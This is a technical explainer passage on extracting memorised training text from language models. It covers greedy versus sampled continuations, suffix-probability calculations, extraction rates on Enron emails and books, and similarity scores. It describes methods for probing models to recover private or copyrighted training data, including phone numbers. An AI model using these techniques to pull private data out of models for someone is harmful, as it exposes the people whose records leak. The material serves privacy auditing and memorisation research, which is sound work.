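# Extracting training data from language models with prefixes and sampled continuations

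## What does it mean to extract training text with a prefix?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large amount of it. The model can later reproduce some of that text word for word. Extraction with a prefix is the usual test for this. The tester gives the model the opening, or prefix, of a text it may have seen in training, then compares what it generates with the original continuation.

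A tester could give a model the start of the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single man in possession", as the prefix and keep back the rest. The rest of the sentence is the true suffix, and whatever the model generates after the prefix is a continuation. Most models would complete this sentence correctly, but people quote it so often that success would be weak evidence that the model had trained on the novel. Serious tests use longer and less famous passages.

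### How a model produces a continuation

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the research on extraction uses stretches of 50 tokens. That is roughly 37 words by the conversion in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of only 25 words in the Pile, a public collection of text that includes books, web pages and computer code. The conversion evidently depends a good deal on the kind of text.

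Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. This is the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product, by the chain rule:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise this probability for the training texts. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the ideal solution to this task is to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models memorise far less than that, since they predict unseen text almost as well as their training text. But the training objective doesn't discourage a model from storing a passage when it has the capacity.

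To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence, and repeats with a new distribution computed for the longer sequence. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Under sampling it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding all but the most probable few. If the model gives "wife" a probability of 0.9 after "must be in want of a", greedy decoding always produces "wife", while sampling produces another word about once in ten runs, and that word then affects the probabilities of all later tokens. The suffix probability is the probability that one sampled continuation exactly matches the true suffix, and it is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each token in that suffix given the tokens before it.

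Extracting text with a prefix assumes a model that continues the text it is given. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tests only such completion models, because a chatbot tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. Testers who work with chatbots usually put an instruction to continue the text before the prefix.

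### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

People use "memorisation" and "extraction" loosely, which causes much confusion. A model has memorised a training text if its weights hold information about that specific text, and someone extracts the text by prompting the model to output it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) offer lawyers a stricter definition of memorisation: a model has memorised a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. They use "extraction" only when a user sets out to get the copy, and "regurgitation" when the model outputs a copy, whatever the user intended.

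The distinction matters in the lawsuit that the *New York Times* brought against Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper's complaint gave examples in which ChatGPT, prompted with anything from a sentence to several paragraphs of an article, reproduced hundreds of words that followed with only scattered changes. OpenAI called this misuse of the product. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could equally find the newspaper on a toothpick, given exact enough instructions for where to look. An elaborate enough prompt can indeed contain the answer, but an ordinary prefix, such as the opening of an article, doesn't contain the several hundred words that come next. If the model produces them nearly exactly, the only plausible source is its weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore treat the copied output as a symptom of what happened in training.

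Membership inference is a different task, in which the tester already has a text and wants to decide from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that membership inference requires having the text in advance, whereas extraction can reveal text the attacker didn't have. Membership inference can also use weaker evidence, such as the model assigning a text a slightly higher probability than expected, even if it never reproduces the text.

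A valid extraction shows that the model memorised the text, and so that the text (or a near-duplicate) was a member of the training data. A failed extraction shows very little. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that models do not memorise all their training data, and that a given procedure does not bring out everything they have memorised. A capable model can also guess predictable text that it never saw, which would not be a valid extraction. To avoid mistaking such guesses for memorisation, testers use matched controls, which are non-members that resemble the tested text and go through the same procedure.

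### The four steps

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the procedure in a general form:

1. Split the text into a prefix p and a true suffix s.
2. Sample N continuations c₁, …, c_N from the model, each starting afresh from p.
3. Give each continuation a similarity score, rᵢ = sim(cᵢ, s), which is higher the closer it comes to the true suffix.
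4. Combine the N scores into one number, R = agg(r₁, …, r_N).

To decide whether a text was in the training data, a tester sets a threshold and predicts "member" when R exceeds it. The similarity score can measure shared wording, such as the longest run of words in common, or similar meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content).

The last step usually takes either the average of the scores (average-of-N) or the highest score (best-of-N). Hallinan and colleagues also consider the minimum and the median, but they find the maximum especially appealing because a model will rarely reproduce a non-member accurately, so a single close match is strong evidence. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) traces the average to SaMIA, a method by Kaneko and colleagues that uses the mean word overlap between the samples and the true suffix. The choice can change the result a great deal.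 If four continuations score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, average-of-N is 0.35, which suggests weak recovery, while best-of-N is 1.0, which suggests perfect recovery of the same text.

Discoverable extraction is the oldest and most common version of the test, and the simplest case of this scheme. The tester generates one continuation, normally by greedy decoding, and counts the text as extracted if the continuation is identical to the true suffix. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines a training example *z*, with a prefix of *a* tokens and a suffix of *k* tokens, as discoverably extractable if running the generation loop *k* times from z₁, …, z_a returns exactly z₁, …, z_{a+k}. In the four steps, N is 1, the score is either 1 or 0, and there is nothing to combine. The test takes little compute and anyone with the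 model can repeat it, which helps to explain why developers, including Google for Gemini and Meta for Llama, have reported discoverable extraction rates when releasing models. It is also strict, since one wrong token in fifty counts as failure. Some researchers therefore accept near-verbatim matches, which differ from the true suffix by no more than a small, stated number of token edits.

### Who runs the test, and what they hold

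Step 3 requires the true suffix, so only an auditor who has it can carry out the full procedure, such as a developer checking its own training data or an author with a copy of her own book. An outsider who has only the opening of a document can carry out steps 1 and 2 but cannot score the results. Maricato models such a person as someone who has the text up to the point where a private detail begins. As Hayes and colleagues observe, the outsider can often check a guessed phone number or card number by other means. No such check exists for ordinary prose, so the outsider has to judge which continuation looks most like memorized text.

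*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reflects this difference in its definitions. A text is discoverably memorised if the model completes it from its true prefix, and extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training set can construct some prompt that produces it. At the time, tests with true prefixes suggested that many models had memorised about 1% of their training data, but attacks without access to the training set had confirmed only a tiny fraction of that.

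One possible explanation was that true prefixes are much better prompts. The other was that outsiders had already been getting training text but couldn't recognise it. To find out, Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched the models' training sets for the output, counting any match of at least 50 tokens. The second explanation was mostly right. The researchers chose the 50-token minimum by checking news articles written after the training data was assembled. Apart from direct quotations, no article shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the data, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

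An auditor still has an advantage over an attacker. In the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of prefix and 65% when given 450. Researchers sometimes describe discoverable extraction as an upper bound on what an attacker could get, but in this study the bound rose with the length of the prefix. Carlini and colleagues inferred that a proper audit probably has to prompt the model with its own training data.

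### Where the test came from

The first large demonstration searched a model's outputs for memorised text, without starting from known training texts. In 2020 many people assumed that large models would reveal little of their training data because they hardly overfit. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the error on training text was only about 10% lower than on unseen text. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this average hid a minority of memorised passages. They had GPT-2 generate 200,000 outputs by each of three methods, starting either from nothing or from five to ten tokens of web text. They then ranked the outputs using six measures meant to identify memorised text, one of which compared how probable a passage was under the model with how well an ordinary file compressor could shrink it. They picked 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings and, with OpenAI's help in searching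 the training data, confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples, including private individuals' contact details. The paper is often dated 2021 because it was presented at a security conference that year.

Six hundred examples from 40 gigabytes of text prove that memorisation happens but reveal very little about how much of it there is. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues took their prompts from the training data itself, which they could do because they studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They defined a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if some k-token string p comes directly before s in the training data and the model, prompted with p, produces s under greedy decoding. They fixed the suffix at 50 tokens and varied the prefix length. The largest model in the study had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. The term "discoverable" derives from the same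 paper, which used the phrase "discoverability phenomenon" for the finding that longer prefixes extracted more text.

In August 2022, Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* supplied 20,000 examples from the Pile, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and asked entrants to recover the suffixes from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo. An entry's score was the number of suffixes it got right before its hundredth wrong guess, within 24 hours of computing. Entrants had to submit guesses without seeing the answers, as an outside attacker would. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, describe the standard approach as generating many candidate suffixes and then ranking them by the probability the model assigns them.

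The benchmark is still in use; *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) draws 1,000 sequences from it. The organisers kept only passages that the model reproduces exactly at some prefix length and whose 50-token prefix has a single continuation in the training data. Existing attacks recovered about 35% of the suffixes at the contest's cut-off. Because of this selection, that figure is useful for comparing attacks but does not estimate how much of the Pile the model has memorised.

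### Why it matters

Privacy is the most direct concern, since a model trained on private messages or medical notes might repeat them to a stranger. Carlini and colleagues add that even public information can do harm when it appears outside the setting where someone shared it. Merely showing that a person's record was in the training set can reveal private information, such as a diagnosis if the developer trained the model only on patients with a certain disease. In copyright, extraction helps show whether a model contains a copy of a work and whether it gives copies to users, and Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs have been asking about extraction results to cite in court. These tests can also help evaluate models, because a high exam mark may reflect recall if the questions were in the training data. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*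 suggests membership inference as a way to look for such contamination without searching the whole training set.

### Measuring success with AUROC

Researchers usually measure how well a membership inference score separates members from non-members with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of members that a test correctly identifies against the share of non-members it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, by the interpretation that Google's *ROC and AUC* gives for classifiers in general. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

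Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and three non-members score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The first member scores higher than all three non-members, the second higher than two, and the third higher than one. The member has the higher score in six of the nine member/non-member pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

AUROC averages over all pairs of members and non-members, so it can look poor even when some texts are badly exposed. For example, a model might reproduce 5% of members perfectly, score the other 95% no differently from non-members, and never reproduce a non-member. The exposed 5% always score higher than non-members and the rest do so half the time, so the AUROC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely better than chance. This average doesn't reflect the risk to a person whose record is among the 5%. Maricato argues on these lines that privacy audits should report extraction document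 by document.

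## Why sample many continuations instead of one?

Discoverable extraction normally tests each text with a single greedy continuation. But language model software usually samples its output, and a user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how likely the model is to produce the true suffix at least once in a given number of attempts.

### How the software picks each token

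At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A setting called temperature, T, divides the logits before this conversion, so a token v with logit y(v) gets the probability

Pr(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(y(u)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already likely, and as T approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding. Higher temperatures even out the differences.

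Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. The size of that group varies from step to step, because one token may reach 0.9 alone or the probability may be spread over hundreds.

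Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. The schemes would change their probabilities as follows (rounded):

| Scheme | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities (T = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, share 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
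| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true text continues with B, greedy decoding always gets it wrong, while every other scheme gets it right in at least a quarter of runs. If the true text continues with D, top-k and top-p with these settings can never produce it, however many continuations the tester samples. Most of the experiments below use top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 1, called "top-40 sampling" from here on.

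A single random sample is less likely than greedy decoding to recover an exact text. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that random sampling schemes aim at novel wording and so work against extraction. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a privacy-auditing toolkit from Meta and a trial of it on 10,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron. The emails are part of the Pile, on which the research group EleutherAI trained the model in the trial, Pythia 12B (12 billion parameters). One greedy continuation contained the true suffix for 4.9% of the emails, and one top-40 continuation for only 2%. Sampling can overtake greedy decoding only when the tester draws more than one sample.

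### One wrong token

Hayes and colleagues use a 100-token passage, split into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, to show why repeated sampling helps. Given the prefix, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions of the suffix, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding always takes the first-ranked token, so it chose the wrong one there and its text then drifted away from the original. With the correct token there, it would have completed the suffix perfectly, because the model ranked every remaining correct token first. Top-40 sampling can choose the second-ranked token, and each sample has a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix.

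The true suffix was also more probable as a whole than the greedy continuation. This can happen because greedy decoding looks only one token ahead. For example, suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and its rival 0.4. After the first, no next token has a probability above 0.3, while after the second, one has a probability of 0.9. The best two-token continuation then has a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if it starts with the first token, and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 if it starts with the second. Greedy decoding still picks the first token because it is more probable on its own.

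Other failures in the same study came from a single wrong fact or heading. In a Wikipedia entry on a Polish village, greedy decoding placed the village south-west of a neighbouring one instead of east; top-40 sampling produces the true suffix with probability 9.74%. In an entry on an Olympic handball player, greedy decoding gave the year of the Games as 1984 instead of 1988 (the true suffix has probability 9.09% under top-40 sampling). In an entry on a sea snail, it began a section headed "Description" instead of "Distribution" (7.5%). The standard test counts all of these as failures, just as it would if the model had never seen the entries.

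Sometimes the greedy continuation is only slightly more probable than the true suffix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation has a probability of 14.77% and the true suffix 14.31%. A user who samples would get the exact text about once in seven attempts, but the greedy test would not detect it.

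### Calculating the suffix probability in one pass

Nobody has to generate a continuation to obtain figures such as 16.2%. For a passage z of 100 tokens with a 50-token prefix, the suffix probability is

p_z = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

The tester feeds the model the entire passage, including the true suffix. A language model computes a next-token distribution for every position in its input, so one pass yields all fifty distributions. The tester applies the decoding scheme to each one (for top-40 sampling, zeroing all but the top 40 tokens and rescaling), looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, and multiplies the fifty probabilities. In practice, the software adds their logarithms and converts the total back at the end, because long products of small numbers lose precision. Researchers call this teacher-forced scoring because the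 model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not from its own output.

The pass takes no more computation than an ordinary greedy test, and its results can be reused. Hayes and colleagues point out that a tester who saves the probability at each position can calculate p_z for other splits of the passage into prefix and suffix by multiplying a different set of those probabilities. To try another value of k or another temperature, the tester only has to transform the saved logits again.

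Suffix probabilities are usually tiny. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a hundred such tokens give about 0.003%. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. Their 2026 paper on near-verbatim extraction calculates that at most nine of the fifty tokens can then have a probability of 0.5 or less. Any token above 0.5 is the model's most likely one, so greedy decoding would pick correctly at 41 or more of the fifty positions if it had the true text up to that point. The suffixes that sampling adds at this threshold are therefore ones where the correct token is the most likely one at all but a few positions.

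The one-pass calculation gives the probability of one exact suffix, so it doesn't cover near-verbatim versions, which are far too numerous to score one by one. It can also disagree with step-by-step generation for numerical reasons. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies compressing text into an embedding from which a model can regenerate it, reports a case where the one-pass check marked every token correct but greedy generation from the same embedding still went wrong. The two calculations process inputs of different lengths and add numbers in a different order, which can reverse the ranking of two almost tied tokens. One early reversal changes everything generated after it. Raising the numerical precision didn't solve the problem. Such a reversal can change the result of a greedy test but should make little difference to a suffix probability, because the probability of the correct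 token hardly changes.

### How many samples does it take?

The chance of extracting a text in repeated attempts follows directly from p_z. One sampled continuation misses the true suffix with probability 1 − p_z. If the tester samples N continuations independently, each starting afresh from the same prefix under the same settings, all of them miss with probability (1 − p_z)ᴺ. The chance of at least one exact match is therefore

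1 − (1 − p_z)ᴺ

To find how many samples give at least a desired chance p of success, set this expression to be at least p and rearrange it to (1 − p_z)ᴺ ≤ 1 − p. Then take logarithms of both sides. Because log(1 − p_z) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

N ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Hayes and colleagues call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples (N in this report) contain the true suffix at least once with probability p or more. The standard greedy test is the special case where n and p are both 1. Under greedy decoding, p_z can only be 0 or 1, so repeating the test gives the same result.

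For the passage with p_z = 0.162, a single attempt misses with probability 0.838. An even chance of success takes log 0.5 / log 0.838 = 3.9 samples, which rounds up to 4. A 90% chance takes 13.03, which rounds up to 14. The average number of attempts until the first success is 1/p_z, or about 6. The average is higher than the number for an even chance because a few unlucky runs last much longer than the rest. The same formulas show how quickly the cost grows for less probable suffixes:

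| Suffix probability | Average attempts to first match | Samples for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 6 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 230 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 6,905 |

Hayes and colleagues tested the formula by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed frequencies of the true suffixes agreed with the calculated probabilities.

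Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, so the tester cannot feed in the true suffix and read off its probabilities. The tester has to estimate p_z by generating N continuations and calculating the share that match the suffix. In the four-step procedure, each continuation scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Average-of-N is then the estimate of p_z, and best-of-N records whether any continuation matched.

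The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is √(p_z(1 − p_z)/N). With 100 samples, the estimate for a suffix with a true probability of 16.2% is typically off by about 4 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. Rare suffixes need many more samples. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when the probability is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one match, and about 100,000 to estimate the probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that a suffix is improbable unless N is large. A suffix with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 299 samples about one time in twenty.

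### What repeated sampling found in the Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, using the first 50 tokens of each as the prefix and the next 50 as the true suffix. They calculated the probability of each suffix under top-40 sampling, then compared the greedy rate with the share of emails extractable at different values of N and p. The maximum rate is the share of suffixes that the model would eventually produce with unlimited samples.

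| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.74 points |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 13 points |

For Pythia 1B, the smallest model Hayes and colleagues discuss in detail, the greedy rate was 0.76%. More text was extracted from larger models at every combination of N and p, and the difference between the greedy and maximum rates grew with model size. Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy tests underestimate extraction more for larger models. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio of the maximum rate to the greedy rate falls from about seven for the 2.8B model to about five for the 12B model. A more practical comparison is the number of samples needed to overtake the greedy rate, which at p = 0.9 was 150 per email for Pythia 1B and 40 for Pythia 12B.

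The maximum rates are below 100% because top-40 sampling gives most suffixes a probability of zero. For Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of the 10,000 true suffixes contained at least one token outside the model's top 40 at that position, so top-40 sampling could never produce them. The maximum therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the model. Without a cutoff, every suffix would have a nonzero probability, so the maximum with unlimited attempts would be 100% and would not measure memorisation.

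The sevenfold figure also describes a maximum that no user or auditor would reach with a realistic number of attempts. At p = 0.9, 500,000 samples per email would extract only 4.4% of the suffixes from Pythia 2.8B, less than half the maximum. That is still more than three times the greedy rate, and the model almost never reproduced emails it hadn't seen in training, so the greedy rate does underestimate how much training data can be extracted.

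A smaller k can help when there are few attempts. With one sample and p = 0.1, top-2 sampling extracted about 1.5% of the emails, more than either greedy decoding or top-40 sampling. As N grew, larger values of k overtook it. Raising k makes some previously excluded true tokens possible, but it takes probability away from the true tokens that were already included. Temperature involves a similar trade-off, so an extraction rate means little unless the tester also reports the decoding settings.

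Text that occurs more often in the training data is easier to extract, especially with repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues took phone numbers that occurred several times in the Pile and used each as the true suffix, with the text before it as the prefix. For Pythia 2.8B, both the greedy and sampled extraction rates rose with the number of repetitions, and the gap between them widened. An audit that relies on greedy decoding would therefore underestimate extraction most for frequently repeated text, which is also the easiest to extract.

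Greedy decoding and sampling can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that EleutherAI also trained on the Pile. With sampling, GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate at every N for the same p. This can happen if GPT-Neo has fewer suffixes in which every token ranks first and more in which one or two tokens rank second. Someone who compared only the greedy rates would choose GPT-Neo, even though it leaks more under normal use.

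These figures are for the Enron emails and do not generalize to the whole Pile. The same Pythia models had lower rates on Wikipedia, for example. Hayes and colleagues also found the underestimate in Llama and OPT, two model families from Meta, and Cooper and colleagues report it for OLMo 2 32B, a newer open model with public training data. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data, greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly, while at least 1.42% had a probability of 0.1% or more.

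Audit tools such as PrivacyGuard now implement the (n, p) measure. When Melis and colleagues tried PrivacyGuard on Pythia 12B, greedy decoding reproduced 4.5% of the Enron suffixes exactly. Under top-40 sampling, 6.8% of the suffixes had a probability above 1%, but only 1.4% had a probability above 50%. Extraction rates are safest to compare within one study, since this greedy rate is about 1.5 times the 3.07% that Hayes and colleagues obtained with the same model, email archive and 50-token split. Melis and colleagues note that the earlier paper doesn't fully describe how the emails were filtered and selected, which may explain the difference.

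### When the greedy rate overstates the risk

A greedy test can also overstate how often a user would see a given suffix. If each of a suffix's fifty tokens ranks first with a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time, so the text counts as extracted. Someone sampling at temperature 1 without a cutoff would get the whole suffix only about once in 194 attempts, and would need 135 attempts for an even chance of getting it at least once.

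The same effect appears in the Enron results when the number of attempts (N) is small and the required certainty (p) is high. For Pythia 2.8B, the sampled rate reached the greedy rate of 1.3% only after more than 17 samples at p = 0.5, and after more than 169 at p = 0.999. With fewer than ten samples and a high p, the sampled rate was close to zero. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a developer could therefore keep N low by limiting how often each user can query the model. This limit gives less protection to a text that many people might prompt for.

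They deliberately recommend no standard values for N and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A developer may not mind if users can easily extract a stock phrase, but even a 10% chance of extracting a private phone number over thousands of attempts may be too much. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues suggest that the threshold for copyright may need to be higher than the 0.1% they use for scientific evidence, since a copy that takes thousands of prompts to obtain poses a limited practical risk.

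A text can also be memorised and still be practically impossible to sample. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that, for some books, a suffix probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the passage, because comparable text from outside the training data had even lower probabilities. At that probability, an exact match would take 10²⁷ samples on average. They therefore propose calling a memorised text extractable only if the model would almost certainly generate it within a realistic number of attempts.

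## How is a continuation scored against the true text?

Discoverable extraction counts only an exact match, so a continuation with one misplaced comma fails just as one on a different subject does. Other similarity scores give partial credit, but they differ so much in what counts as similar that the same continuation can score 0.04 on one and 0.78 on another.

Suppose the true suffix is "the red fox jumped over the low stone wall" and the model generates "the red fox leapt over the old stone wall". Suppose it also generates "the old dog slept under the long stone bench", which has the same grammar but describes a different scene. All three have nine words. Researchers may count tokens, words or characters, and the choice affects the scores; this example counts words. In the formulas, c is a continuation, s is the true suffix, and |c| and |s| are their lengths.

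### Exact match and edit distance

Exact match is 1 if c = s and 0 otherwise, so both continuations score 0. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts differ:

Ham(c, s) = number of positions i where cᵢ ≠ sᵢ

The Hamming distance is 2 for the fox continuation and 6 for the dog one. It requires texts of equal length, and a single missing word puts every later word out of position. If the model generated "red fox jumped over the low stone wall and", eight of the nine words would be in the right order, but the Hamming distance would be 9.

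The Levenshtein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For the shifted sentence it is only 2 (insert "the" at the start, delete "and" at the end). For the fox and dog continuations it is 2 and 6, the same as the Hamming distance. Software calculates it by filling in a table in which D[i, j] is the distance between the first i words of the continuation and the first j words of the suffix:

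D[i, j] = min( D[i−1, j] + 1, D[i, j−1] + 1, D[i−1, j−1] + m )

Here m is 0 if the two current words are the same and 1 if they differ. The table starts with D[i, 0] = i and D[0, j] = j, and its last cell holds the distance. To turn the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, researchers often divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. The fox continuation then scores 1 − 2/9, or 0.78, and the dog continuation scores 0.33.

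Near-verbatim extraction limits this distance. Cooper and colleagues (2026) accept up to five Levenshtein edits in a 50-token suffix. The fox continuation would fail under the same proportional limit because two of its nine words are wrong.

Allowing edits also changes the probability of success. Instead of the suffix probability, the tester needs the total probability of all continuations within the tolerance ε:

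p(ε) = Σ Pr(v | prefix), summed over every v with distance(v, s) ≤ ε

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token suffix differ from it by at most two substitutions. Nearly all of them are nonsense with negligible probability, so Cooper and colleagues search for the most probable ones. Their method, a form of beam search, extends each partial continuation with the model's top 40 next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results at each step. At the last token it returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The summed probability of those within the tolerance is a lower bound on p(ε), because the search may have missed others. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

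For the *Great Gatsby* passage whose suffix probability is 14.31%, this lower bound is 71.6%. A user who samples from that prefix would therefore usually get the passage, either exactly or with a few small differences.

Exact matching misses many passages that near-verbatim matching catches. Llama 2 70B had a near-verbatim probability of at least 0.1% for 4,324 passages of the novel, but 1,606 of those had an exact-match probability below 0.1%. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-40 sampling. The differences were typically as small as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book.

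A looser test could also count lucky guesses as extraction, so the study used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B as a control. On Wikipedia passages from the model's training data, allowing five edits raised the greedy extraction rate from 0.61% to 1.62%, and the share of passages with a probability of at least 0.1% from 1.42% to 2.57%. On the control passages, the rates stayed near zero at every tolerance. This suggests that a model rarely gets within five edits of the true fifty tokens by guessing.

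### Shared words in any order

The simplest way to give more partial credit is to compare vocabularies. Let T(s) be the set of distinct words in the suffix and T(c) the set of distinct words in the continuation. Token-set overlap is the share of the suffix's vocabulary that also appears in the continuation, and Jaccard similarity is the share of their combined vocabulary that they have in common:

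overlap(c, s) = |T(c) ∩ T(s)| / |T(s)|

Jaccard(c, s) = |T(c) ∩ T(s)| / |T(c) ∪ T(s)|

The suffix has eight distinct words, since "the" occurs twice, and the fox continuation also has eight. They share six words and have ten distinct words between them. The overlap is therefore 6/8 = 0.75 and the Jaccard similarity is 6/10 = 0.60.

Neither measure depends on word order. If the model generated the true suffix backwards, starting with "wall stone low", both would be 1. Both measures also count words such as "the" and "of", which almost any English continuation will contain.

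ROUGE-N is a measure from research on automatic summaries that takes account of repetition and, for larger N, of local word order. (Its N is the length of a phrase and has nothing to do with the number of continuations.) It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-N(c, s) = Σ min(count of g in c, count of g in s) / Σ (count of g in s), summed over the n-grams g in s

The fox continuation contains seven of the suffix's nine words, counting "the" twice, so ROUGE-1 is 0.78. It contains four of the eight two-word phrases ("the red", "red fox", "over the" and "stone wall"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.50. It contains only one of the seven three-word phrases, "the red fox", so ROUGE-3 is 0.14. The dog continuation scores 0.33 for single words and 0 for longer phrases.

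### Shared wording in order

Two other measures are based on the longest sequence of words that the texts share. A common subsequence keeps the words in order but may skip some, while a common substring is an unbroken run. The longest common subsequence in the fox example is "the red fox over the stone wall", which is 7 of the suffix's 9 words. ROUGE-L uses this length. The longest common substring is "the red fox", which is 3 words.

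Subsequences can make unrelated texts look related, because common words tend to appear in the same order by chance. The dog continuation shares a subsequence of three words with the suffix ("the", "the" and "stone") but no two consecutive words. The effect grows with length, since longer passages give common words more chances to match. Substrings can make copied text look less related than it is. One changed word in the middle of a perfect copy cuts the longest shared substring roughly in half, and a continuation with ten separate copied phrases of equal length scores no better than a continuation with only one of them.

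Coverage, as Hallinan and colleagues define it, counts all the copied runs above a minimum length L:

Cov_L(c, s) = number of words of s that lie in a run of at least L words also found in c, divided by |s|

With a minimum run length of L = 3, only "the red fox" counts, and the fox continuation scores 3/9, or 0.33. With L = 2, "over the" and "stone wall" also count, and the score rises to 7/9, or 0.78. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the minimum run length.

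Hallinan and colleagues also use the Creativity Index, which combines coverage at several lengths. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, designed it for a different purpose, to measure how original a piece of writing is. For each minimum length L, they calculated the share of the text's words that do not belong to any run of L or more words found in a large reference collection, and then added up these shares over a range of lengths. Their collection had 900 million web documents. In the extraction test, a single continuation takes the place of the collection, and the words in question are those of the true suffix:

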